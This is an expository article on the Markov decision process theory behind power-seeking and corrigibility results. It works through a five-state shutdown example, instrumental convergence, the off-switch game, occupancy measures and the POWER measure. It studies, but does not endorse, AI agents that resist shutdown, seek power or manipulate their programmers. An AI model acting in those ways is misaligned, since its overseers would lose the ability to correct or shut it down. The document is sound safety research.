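# The Markov decision process and reinforcement learning theory behind power-seeking and corrigibility results

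## Markov decision processes and the questions the theorems ask

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices, each of which affects its reward and the situation it faces next. MDPs are the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and reward. Over the past decade or so, researchers concerned about losing control of artificial intelligence have used MDPs and related models to prove theorems about whether most goals favour gaining power and avoiding shutdown, and whether anyone can build a capable agent that accepts shutdown.

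Both began as informal arguments. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract those tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual form, the *instrumental convergence thesis*: certain intermediate aims raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Self-preservation is the standard example. If a goal extends into the future, an agent that still exists in the future can often do something to advance it, and this holds even if the designers gave the agent no concern for its own survival. (Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive", because it suggests a psychological urge. People don't have a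 drive to fill out tax returns, but doing so averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want.)

One problem with the thesis is that an agent may have many goals at once. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that self-preservation can serve one goal and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. On this view, the thesis predicts little about a particular agent until someone specifies all its goals and how it weighs them. The phrase "a wide range" is also vague. A theorem has to replace it with a count of how many of the agent's possible goals in a given environment favour staying on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) set out to supply such a count, partly in answer to critics who suspected that the whole worry comes from imagining human instincts in machines.

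The question about accepting shutdown has its own vocabulary. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they list four conditions as a minimum:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
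- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

Soares and colleagues want an agent that has no incentive to resist correction, not just one that is prevented from resisting. If designers penalize the agent for deceiving people, it may still gain by changing what the programmers believe in some way that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover. A program that searches for such a method seems dangerous to them, even if everyone expects the search to fail.

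Most of the theorems deal with a smaller problem, close to the first condition. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's version, which Thorstad restates, the task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The competence requirement makes this hard, because a program that does nothing would meet the other requirements.

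### The parts of an MDP

A small example with five states is enough to show how the parts fit together.

```
s0 --OFF--> off          (stays there forever)
s0 --ON---> h ---> A     (stays there forever)
            h ---> B     (stays there forever)
```

The agent starts at s0. If it takes the action OFF, it moves to the state "off", which represents shutdown, and never leaves. If it takes ON, it moves to a hub, h, and then to either A or B, where it also stays forever.

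A *state* is a description of the agent's situation, complete enough that knowing more about the past would not help predict the future. The word "Markov" refers to this completeness. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats it as a restriction on what counts as a state rather than on the decision process. An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent in a state. The *transition probability* $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In the example these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but the general theory also allows values in between. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for which action to take in each state.

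*Reward* is a number, $R(s)$, that the agent receives for each step it spends in state $s$. The model uses reward to represent a goal, which relies on a substantive assumption that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal captures well whatever people mean by goals and purposes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls this the reward hypothesis. Any doubt about it also applies to every theorem that identifies goals with reward functions.

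The agent's *return* is the total reward it collects, after multiplying each reward by a *discount rate* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

$$G = R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. With $\gamma$ below 1, the infinite sum stays finite, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets discounting as a chance of $1-\gamma$ at every step that the interaction ends. The interaction then lasts about ten steps on average when $\gamma = 0.9$, and about five when $\gamma = 0.8$.

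The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ gives the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$. An *optimal policy* attains the highest possible value from every state, and every finite MDP has at least one. That highest value, $V^*$, satisfies the *Bellman equation* (strictly, the Bellman optimality equation, since a similar equation holds for the value of any fixed policy):

$$V^*(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s')$$

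The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever the best action leads. The equation replaces a calculation over infinite futures with a system of equations, one per state. With five states, you can solve the system by hand. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and in problems of that size real learners only approximate an optimal policy. Many of the theorems, including the best-known ones about power, apply to optimal policies.

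An *absorbing state* is one that every action leads straight back to, so its value is $R(s)/(1-\gamma)$. The states off, A and B are all absorbing. Textbooks usually give an absorbing state zero reward because it marks the end of an episode. Murphy does this, as do Sutton and Barto. Turner and colleagues instead let an absorbing state have any reward. If off had to have zero reward and h also had zero reward, a positive reward at A or B would be enough to favour ON, and negative rewards at both would favour OFF. The claim that most goals favour staying on would then depend on how many of the reward functions under consideration gave A or B a positive reward.

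### A goal that favours staying on, until it doesn't

Suppose the reward is 5 per step in off, 6 in A, and 0 in the other three states, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Then off has value $5/0.1 = 50$ and A has value $6/0.1 = 60$. The hub has reward 0 and is one step from A, so its value is $0.9 \times 60 = 54$. From s0, OFF yields $0.9 \times 50 = 45$ and ON yields $0.9 \times 54 = 48.6$, so the optimal policy takes ON and then goes to A.

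At $\gamma = 0.8$ the same steps give 25 for off, 30 for A and 24 for the hub. OFF now yields 20 and ON yields 19.2, so shutdown is optimal even though the environment and the rewards are unchanged. ON leads to A one step later than OFF leads to off, and at this discount rate the delay lowers the return by more than the extra point of reward raises it.

OFF yields $5\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ and ON yields $6\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, so ON yields more exactly when $6\gamma > 5$, that is, when $\gamma$ exceeds 5/6. On Murphy's reading, such an agent expects to last more than about six steps. A statement such as "this goal favours avoiding shutdown" is therefore incomplete without a discount rate.

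(Readers who check these numbers against a textbook may get 50 and 54 in place of 45 and 48.6. Turner and colleagues count reward from the starting state onwards, while Sutton and Barto count from the first reward after the first action. Since s0 pays nothing, the choice of convention divides both totals by $\gamma$ and leaves the ranking alone.)

One way to take delay out of the comparison is to maximise *average reward*, the long-run reward per step. Policies that do this are called *average-optimal*. Temporary gains and losses, including any reward at the hub, don't affect which policies are average-optimal. In the example, the reward per step is 5 at off and 6 at A, so the average-optimal policy takes ON. More generally, ON is average-optimal here whenever the reward at A or B is at least as high as the reward at off. Turner and colleagues' result that applies most directly to shutdown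 is about average-optimal policies. They leave the link between that result and policies that are optimal at a discount rate just below 1 to future work.

Some goals favour shutdown. Swapping the rewards of off and A, so that off has reward 6 and A has reward 5, makes OFF optimal at every discount rate above zero. To say whether such goals are rare, one has to consider all reward functions and decide how to count them.

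### Why an agent that cannot learn its reward acts on the average

So far the agent has had a single, known reward function. Suppose instead that an agent in an ordinary MDP has a probability distribution over reward functions and no way to learn which one is right. It then acts exactly as it would if it were certain of their mean. Uncertainty about what people want therefore doesn't by itself make the agent more cautious or more likely to leave its off switch alone.

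*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) contains a proof, adapted from a result by Ramachandran and Amir (2007), and the core of it takes one line. The expected return of a fixed policy is a weighted sum of the state rewards, in which the weight $w_\pi(s)$ is the discounted number of visits that the policy is expected to make to state $s$. Those weights depend on the policy and the transitions, and the reward has no influence on them. So the average over possible rewards passes straight through the sum:

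$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_s w_\pi(s)\,R(s)\Big] = \sum_s w_\pi(s)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)]$$

The left side is what the uncertain agent maximises, and the right side is the policy's return under the mean reward. The two sides are equal for every policy, so the same policies maximise both.

For example, suppose the reward at off is still certain to be 5, while the rewards at A and B are equally likely to be 12 and 0 respectively, or the reverse. The mean reward is then 6 at both A and B. As before, the agent takes ON at $\gamma = 0.9$, for an expected return of 48.6, and OFF at $\gamma = 0.8$. Taking ON carries an even chance of staying forever in a state with zero reward, but this doesn't affect the choice.

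If we add a signal at the hub that reveals which hypothesis is true, the agent can enter whichever state gives reward 12. ON is then worth 97.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 38.4 at $\gamma = 0.8$, more than OFF in both cases. The one-line proof no longer applies because the agent's choice at the hub now varies with the true reward, and so the weights do too.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the mean-reward fact as well known and builds its argument on this exception, using a human's decision to press the switch as evidence about reward. Information makes staying on more attractive in the five-state example, but in this game it gives the agent a reason to leave the switch working. Whether learning helps with shutdown therefore depends on where the information comes from and what the agent must do to get it.

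### The families of results

The theorems fall into six families, some of which do not use MDPs. Thornley (2024) works with preferences between *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) consider the reward functions an agent might have learned in training. Thorstad sets out the assumptions of both theorems and argues that neither supports strong conclusions about catastrophe without further premises. The last family concerns *regret*, the difference between the reward a reference policy would have earned and the reward the learner earned.

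| Family | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry counting (Turner and colleagues) | A finite MDP, an optimal policy, and one set of options that contains a copy of another | Among the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger set as favour the smaller; average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown |
| Training-compatible rewards (Krakovna and Kramár) | Every reward function that fits the training is equally likely; $\gamma$ is close to 1 | In a new situation with many states the agent can keep returning to, it probably avoids shutdown |
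| Indifference (Soares and colleagues) | Designers match the payoff for shutting down to the payoff available if nobody presses the button | In a simple model, the agent has no incentive to prevent or cause the press |
| Off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The agent maximises a human's utility but is unsure what it is; the human chooses rationally | Letting the human decide is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better if the action might be good or bad |
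| Preference axioms (Thornley) | Six conditions on preference and planning, including indifference to attempts to manipulate the button | An agent that prefers what follows one state of the button to what follows the other reliably tries to prevent or cause the press |
| Regret bounds | A learner that does not know its environment in advance and, in some versions, can ask for help | A ceiling on regret |

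## Occupancy measures and the linear programme for optimal policies

A policy's *visit distribution* is a vector that gives the expected discounted number of visits the policy makes to each state. Much of the literature calls it an *occupancy measure*. Its entries are the weights used in the proof that an uncertain agent acts on its mean reward. Many results about power compare sets of visit distributions, because the set available from a state contains everything about the agent's options that can affect its return.

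Turner and colleagues define the visit distribution of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ as

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}]$$

where $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a vector with a 1 in the entry for the agent's state at step $t$ and 0 everywhere else. Each step adds $\gamma^t$ to one entry, or spreads it over several if chance decides where the agent is. The entries sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so despite the name this is not a probability distribution until someone multiplies it by $1-\gamma$.

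If $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector of state rewards, the weighted sum from the mean-reward proof becomes the dot product $V^\pi(s) = \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)\cdot\mathbf{r}$. From s0 in the five-state example, there are three visit distributions:

| Course | s0 | off | h | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF | 1 | $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ON, then A | 1 | 0 | $\gamma$ | $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ | 0 |
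| ON, then B | 1 | 0 | $\gamma$ | 0 | $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ |

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the rows are (1, 9, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9, 0, 8.1). With reward 5 at off, 6 at A and 0 elsewhere, the dot products are 45, 48.6 and 0, which match the earlier calculation.

This example has four *deterministic* policies (policies that take one fixed action in each state), since s0 and h offer two actions each. Two of them take OFF at s0 and differ only at h. The agent never reaches h under either, so they have the same visit distribution.

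### The programme and its dual

Listing every policy soon becomes hopeless. With 20 states and two actions in each, there are more than a million deterministic policies. A *linear programme*, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, finds the best one with only 40 unknowns. Each unknown $x(s,a)$ is the discounted number of visits to $s$ on which the agent takes action $a$. If $d(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, the programme is:

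$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a x(s',a) = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s', \qquad x(s,a) \ge 0$$

The equations express conservation of flow, which means that visits to a state equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation for s0 is $x(\text{s0},\text{OFF}) + x(\text{s0},\text{ON}) = 1$, and the equation for off is $x(\text{off}) = 0.9\,x(\text{s0},\text{OFF}) + 0.9\,x(\text{off})$. Solving the second equation shows that $x(\text{off})$ is nine times $x(\text{s0},\text{OFF})$.

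Every policy yields a solution of these equations, and every non-negative solution comes from some policy. That policy takes action $a$ in a visited state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$, as the lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* explain.

Every linear programme has a partner, its *dual*, with one unknown per equation. Here the unknowns are the state values:

$$\min_V \sum_s d(s)\,V(s) \quad \text{subject to}\quad V(s) \ge R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \ \text{ for every } s, a$$

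This is the Bellman equation with its maximum replaced by one inequality per action. To see the connection, multiply each inequality by $x(s,a)$ and add them all up. The flow equations reduce the terms in $V$ to $\sum_s d(s)V(s)$, and what remains is

$$\sum_s d(s)\,V(s) \ \ge\ \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,R(s)$$

So any $V$ that satisfies the inequalities puts a ceiling on every policy's return. The duality theorem of linear programming adds that the lowest ceiling equals the highest return. (Sources disagree about which programme is the "primal". Van Roy (2025), in *Linear Programming*, gives that name to the programme over visits, while *Linear programming formulation* gives it to the one over values.)

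In the example, the inequality for off is $V(\text{off}) \ge 5 + 0.9\,V(\text{off})$, so $V(\text{off}) \ge 50$. Similarly, $V(\text{A}) \ge 60$ and $V(\text{h}) \ge 54$. At s0, OFF gives $V(\text{s0}) \ge 45$ and ON gives $V(\text{s0}) \ge 48.6$, so the minimum is 48.6. Only s0 has weight in the objective, so $V(\text{off})$ can be anything from 50 to 54 without changing this minimum. Van Roy gives every state a positive weight, which makes the optimal value function $V^*$ the only solution.

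*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) interprets the dual values as *shadow prices*. The dual value of 54 at h is how much one extra start there would add to the total return. The agent would lose 3.6 by taking OFF, the difference between 48.6 and 45. At an optimum, the agent never takes an action that has such a gap.

### Why some deterministic policy is always optimal

The solutions of the flow equations form a *polytope*, a flat-sided body like a polygon or a cube, in any number of dimensions. The sides are flat because the constraints are linear. The body is bounded because adding up all the flow equations fixes the total number of visits at $1/(1-\gamma)$. In the example, seven unknowns and five equations leave two dimensions, and the polytope is a triangle whose corners are the three courses in the table. A policy that takes ON with probability $p$, and then A with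 probability $q$, sits inside the triangle at

$$(1-p)\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{OFF}} + pq\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{A}} + p(1-q)\,\mathbf{f}_{\text{B}}$$

A *vertex* is a point that is not a mixture of two other points in the polytope. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that the deterministic policies yield exactly the vertices. To see why each one yields a vertex, suppose a deterministic policy's visits were a mixture of two other policies' visits, both different from its own. Visits can't be negative, so in any state the other two policies reach, they could never take an action that the deterministic policy doesn't take. All three policies would then behave identically in every state they reach, so their visits would be the same, which contradicts the assumption.

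Conversely, every vertex comes from a deterministic policy. The programme has one equation per state, and at a vertex of a programme with $k$ equations, at most $k$ unknowns are positive. Each visited state needs at least one action with a positive entry, so if the policy visits every state, each state has exactly one such action and the policy is deterministic. If some states are unvisited, their equations drop out and the same argument applies to the rest. Policies that differ only in unvisited states share a vertex, and *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) also has to allow for this in problems with a fixed number of steps.

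Some vertex is therefore always optimal. The return of a mixture is the same mixture of the returns, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. A randomised policy can match the best deterministic policy but can't do better.

### Reward space as a set of cones

We now fix the polytope and vary the reward. A vertex $\mathbf{f}_i$ is optimal for every reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ that satisfies $\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\mathbf{r} \ge \mathbf{f}_j\cdot\mathbf{r}$ for all other vertices $\mathbf{f}_j$. Each inequality restricts $\mathbf{r}$ to a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. The reward vectors that satisfy all the inequalities form a *cone*, meaning that every positive multiple of a vector in the set is also in the set. (Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal.) Together the cones fill reward space, and two or more vertices are optimal for any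 reward vector on a shared boundary.

For OFF, the cone is the set of rewards with

$$R(\text{off}) \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,R(\text{h}) + \gamma \max\{R(\text{A}), R(\text{B})\}$$

With rewards of 6 at A and 0 at h and B, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the boundary is at a reward of 5.4 for off, so ON is optimal at 5.3 and OFF is optimal at 5.5. An optimal policy stays at one vertex until the reward crosses a boundary, then jumps to another.

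A small error in the reward can therefore lead to a very bad policy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an environment with three states: a common state with reward 0, an instrumental goal with reward −1, and a terminal goal with a large reward. After each visit to the terminal goal, the agent spends a long time in the common state, so no policy can visit the terminal goal often. This makes the triangle of feasible long-run distributions nearly flat, and the true reward points almost along the boundary between two cones. If the designers' reward gives the instrumental goal slight credit for leading to the terminal one, that reward falls in the wrong cone. The optimal policy then stays at the instrumental goal forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

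Some visit distributions are never the unique best because their cone has no interior. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if, for some reward function and discount rate, it has strictly higher value than every other one available from the same state. All three rows of the table are non-dominated, since a reward of 1 at only off, A or B makes the corresponding row the unique best.

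Their example of a dominated course is alternating between two states that the agent could each occupy permanently. Call the states C and D, start at C, and set $\gamma = 1/2$. Discounted visits to C and D are then:

- (2, 0) for staying at C
- (1, 1) for moving to D and staying there
- (4/3, 2/3) for alternating

The last vector is one third of the first plus two thirds of the second. The value of alternating is therefore a weighted average of the other two values whatever the rewards, so it can tie with them but never exceed both. If the agent had to leave D immediately, the second option would be unavailable and a high reward at D would make alternating strictly best.

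Alternating still yields a vertex of the polytope of state-action visits, $x(s,a)$, as every deterministic policy does. But a reward on states doesn't depend on which action the agent took, so only the visits summed over actions matter, and summing them puts some vertices inside the resulting shape or on one of its edges. A reward for the action of crossing between C and D would make alternating strictly best.

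### The probability that an action is optimal

Given a probability distribution over reward functions, Turner and colleagues define the *optimality probability* of an action as the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it. Geometrically, this is the probability that the reward function lies in the cone of a vertex whose policy takes that action.

Suppose the five states have independent rewards, each uniform between 0 and 1. A uniform draw is at least $c$ with probability $1-c$, so the chance that OFF is optimal is 1 minus the average of the right-hand side of the condition above. The mean of $R(\text{h})$ is 1/2 and the mean of the larger of two uniform draws is 2/3, which gives

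$$P(\text{OFF}) = 1 - \frac{1-\gamma}{2} - \frac{2\gamma}{3} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\gamma}{6}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, this gives shutdown a probability of 0.35. ON has the remaining 0.65, split equally between its two cones at 0.325 each. Shutdown is therefore the most probable single course of the three, and ON is the more probable action only because it leads to the other two. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the agent cares only about the next state, and ON and shutdown become equally probable.

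These numbers depend on the distribution. If all the probability is on a single reward function, each action's optimality probability is 0 or 1, and both actions get 1 if that function's rewards are all equal. Ties have probability zero under any continuous distribution, because the boundary between two cones has no volume. Turner and colleagues also prove that if the distribution covers some box of reward vectors, however small, every non-dominated visit distribution has a positive chance of being strictly optimal. This holds because scaling a reward function and adding a constant to it can move it into the box without changing which policies are best. In their main theorems, they avoid picking one distribution by permuting rewards among the states.

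### Letting the discount rate approach 1

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the entries for absorbing states grow without limit. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ keeps them finite, and the limit is what Turner and colleagues call a *recurrent state distribution*:

$$\mathbf{d}^{\pi,s} = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} (1-\gamma)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma)$$

It gives the long-run share of time that the policy spends in each state. For "ON, then A", the entries are $1-\gamma$ at s0, $\gamma(1-\gamma)$ at h and $\gamma^2$ at A, which tend to 0, 0 and 1 as $\gamma \to 1$. In this limit, the three courses amount to staying permanently in off, A or B. Alternating between C and D spends half the time in each, which is still a mixture of staying permanently in C and staying permanently in D, and so is dominated as before.

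The dot product $\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ is now average reward. If rewards are independent draws from any one continuous distribution, OFF is average-optimal with probability 1/3, because off, A and B are equally likely to have the largest reward. At lower discount rates, this probability also depends on the shape of the distribution.

Average reward has its own linear programme, in which the variables are long-run visit frequencies that sum to 1 and the flow equations have no discount or start term. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the vertex count works as before, because the requirement that frequencies sum to 1 replaces the one flow equation that is redundant. However, Van Roy states this programme only for environments in which each policy eventually settles into the same set of states wherever it starts.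 An environment with several absorbing states breaks that condition. For example, an agent that starts at h can never reach off, yet spending all its time in off satisfies every flow equation. Recurrent state distributions avoid the problem because they are defined as limits from a particular starting state.

### Preferences that no reward expresses

Turner and colleagues count reward functions on states, so their count leaves out preferences that no such function can express. A reward on states can't distinguish two ways of behaving that produce the same expected discounted visits to each state. At $\gamma = 1/2$, alternating between C and D produces the same visits as a single lottery at the start, with a one-third chance of staying at C forever and a two-thirds chance of moving to D for good. Someone might reasonably prefer the variety of alternating to the lottery, but no reward on states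 can express that preference.

Letting the reward depend on actions fixes that case but not others. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. They find cases of each kind that no Markov reward captures. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses a failure in which two policies differ only in a state that neither reaches, so they have equal value under every reward. In the five-state example, no reward can specify what a shut-down agent should have done at the hub.

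A more interesting failure occurs with two states and two actions, when the acceptable policies are those that use each action in exactly one state. If both acceptable policies are optimal and visit both states, then both actions are optimal in each state. Every combination of these actions is therefore optimal, including the two unacceptable policies. Abel and colleagues give the everyday example of "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is only a position. A designer could add the last direction to the state and reward repeating it, but this would change the MDP.

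To test whether a suitable reward exists, Abel and colleagues swap the knowns and unknowns in the linear programme. They compute the visit distributions of the acceptable policies, and of every policy that differs from one of them by a single action, then solve for rewards that make the acceptable policies tie and beat the rest by the largest margin. In small random environments, some of the policy sets they sampled were inexpressible under nearly every setting they tried, and failures were more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several reward functions used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

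How much this matters depends on what a reward must do to express a task. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any deterministic policy whose choices depend only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. They set a stricter standard, that the reward must rank all policies correctly, because real training seldom reaches the optimum and the ranking of suboptimal policies then matters. They prove three limits under this standard.

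The first concerns several objectives, which one reward can replace only if the designer's ranking amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose a designer wants to maximise the smaller of the visits to A and the visits to B. The best policy takes ON and flips a coin at h, which gives 4.05 discounted visits to each at $\gamma = 0.9$. That point is the midpoint of one side of the triangle, and no linear function is higher there than at both ends. A cap on visits to A raises the same difficulty, because the optimum may be a coin flip between two vertices, and a reward that penalises visits to A can at most make the two vertices tie.

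The second case is attitudes to risk. A designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, and economists model such caution by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the payoff. Skalse and Abate show that for $\gamma \ge 0.5$, if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories identically, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. Taking the logarithm preserves the ranking but changes the returns in a different way, so no second reward function can have a return equal to the logarithm of the first one's. A suitable reward can exist in a particular environment, such as one shaped like a tree, but the designer would need to know that environment in detail, and the reward would fail elsewhere.

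The third limit is the most directly relevant to corrigibility. Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if it concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does, as in "always be able to return to the start state". In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way the modal task does, but no single reward does so in every environment unless the task's dependence on the environment is trivial. Soares and colleagues' fourth condition, that the agent preserve its programmers' ability to shut it down, is also about what remains possible. A designer who knows the environment can list the states from which shutdown is still possible and penalise all the others, but the same list may be wrong in an unfamiliar environment.

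## Power defined as average optimal value

Like the modal tasks that Skalse and Abate describe, power concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it with a number, POWER, for each state of an MDP.

### Building the definition

The optimal value $V^*_R(s)$ measures how well an agent starting in state $s$ can do if its goal is the reward function $R$. Its average over a distribution of reward functions measures how well the agent can do across many goals. In the five-state example, with independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, this average is 5 at the off state and 6.5 at the hub.

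Turner and colleagues find two faults in average optimal value as a measure of power. First, it includes the reward of the current state, which the agent receives whatever it does. If state h always gave a reward of 100, its average value would rise by almost 100, even though the agent would have no new options there. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the current state's reward from the measure.

The second fault is that the average grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 50 at off and 66.5 at the hub, mainly because the agent counts more of the future. After the subtraction, the remaining rewards carry weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3, \dots$, which add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ makes the weights sum to 1:

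$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

(Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ alone would keep the number finite, but the POWER of off would then be $\gamma/2$, which falls as the agent becomes less patient even though its options there stay the same.) POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards that an optimal agent can expect from the next step onwards.

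At off, the agent collects $R(\text{off})$ forever, so POWER is 1/2. At the hub it picks the better of A and B, which gives 2/3, the mean of the larger of two uniform draws. At s0, POWER is the mean of

$$\max\big\{R(\text{off}),\ (1-\gamma)R(\text{h}) + \gamma\max\{R(\text{A}),R(\text{B})\}\big\}$$

The mean of the larger of a uniform draw and a fixed number $x$ is $(1+x^2)/2$. Substituting the second term in the braces for $x$ and averaging over its distribution gives $2/3 + \gamma^2/12$, which is 0.734 at $\gamma = 0.9$. As $\gamma \to 1$, the average approaches 3/4, the mean of the largest of three draws.

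POWER at off is 1/2 rather than 0 because an agent with no choices still receives an average reward. POWER is therefore informative about control only when compared between states. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to at least as much POWER on average. ON leads to 2/3 and OFF to 1/2, so ON seeks more POWER. Both values are below the 0.734 at s0, so the agent loses POWER either way, and ON seeks more POWER only in the sense that it loses less.

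### Bounds, patience and reversible actions

A state's POWER is at most the average, over reward functions, of the highest reward anywhere in the environment. A state reaches this bound if the agent can move from it to any state in one step and stay there. With five independent uniform rewards, the bound is 5/6. The start state's POWER is lower because the agent can't stay at s0 or h.

POWER is also Lipschitz continuous in $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, so a change in the discount rate changes POWER by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Each entry of a visit distribution is a ratio of polynomials in $\gamma$ that grows no faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the normalisation cancels that growth. Taking maxima and averages can't make the result steeper. So if one action leads to strictly more POWER than another in the limit $\gamma = 1$, it also does so at every discount rate close enough to 1.

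The third property concerns two states, $s$ and $s'$, that the agent can move between in one step, in either direction, with certainty. If all rewards lie between $b$ and $c$, then

$$|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}(s',\gamma)| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

To see why, suppose $s$ has more POWER. An agent at $s'$ can step to $s$ and continue from there. At worst it receives $b$ on that first step, which carries weight $1-\gamma$, so

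$$\text{POWER}(s') \ge (1-\gamma)b + \gamma\,\text{POWER}(s)$$

Rearranging, the difference is at most $(1-\gamma)(\text{POWER}(s)-b)$, and POWER can't exceed $c$.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states can differ by at most 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. A patient agent that can pick up a tool or put it down at any time has almost as much POWER without the tool as with it. If undoing an action takes $k$ steps that are certain to succeed, repeating the argument gives a bound of $(c-b)(1-\gamma^k)$, which also shrinks to zero as $\gamma \to 1$. For very patient agents, large differences in POWER therefore come from actions that the agent can't reliably undo, such as shutdown, where the gap between s0 and off approaches 1/4 as $\gamma \to 1$.

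### What the number depends on

These values all assume independent uniform rewards. If all the probability is instead on the reward function that gives 1 at off and 0 elsewhere, off has POWER 1, the highest possible. So does s0, because the agent can go straight to off. The states h, A and B have POWER 0, so OFF is now the POWER-seeking action.

A milder change also reverses the ranking of off and the hub. POWER at off equals the mean reward there, so off ranks above the hub whenever that mean exceeds 2/3, as it does when the reward at off is uniform between 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.75. A claim that shutdown means low POWER is therefore partly a claim about which goals are likely, unless one can show that it holds for most distributions of a given kind, as Turner and colleagues do by permuting rewards.

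POWER also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues give an example with two states. From the left state, the agent can easily reach two final states. From the right state, it can easily reach only one, but it can reach two more by finding two particular actions among $10^{10^{10}}$. As $\gamma \to 1$, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that hasn't found the two actions can achieve only 1/2 on average on the right, so it does better on the left. To handle such cases, Turner and colleagues define a variant of POWER that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best one the agent knows.

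### When seeking POWER is a detour

Since POWER is built from optimal value, one might suspect that optimal agents seek it by definition. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. An environment of the following shape produces their numbers:

```
start --WAIT--> w            (can stay at w, or move on to fork)
start --GO----> fork ---> X  (stays forever)
                fork ---> Y  (stays forever)
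```

With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma \to 1$, w has POWER 3/4, because the agent can settle at w, X or Y. The fork has POWER 2/3, because the agent can settle only at X or Y. WAIT therefore seeks more POWER than GO. But GO is optimal with probability 2/3, because that is the chance that X or Y has the highest of the three rewards, and going through w would only delay the agent's arrival.

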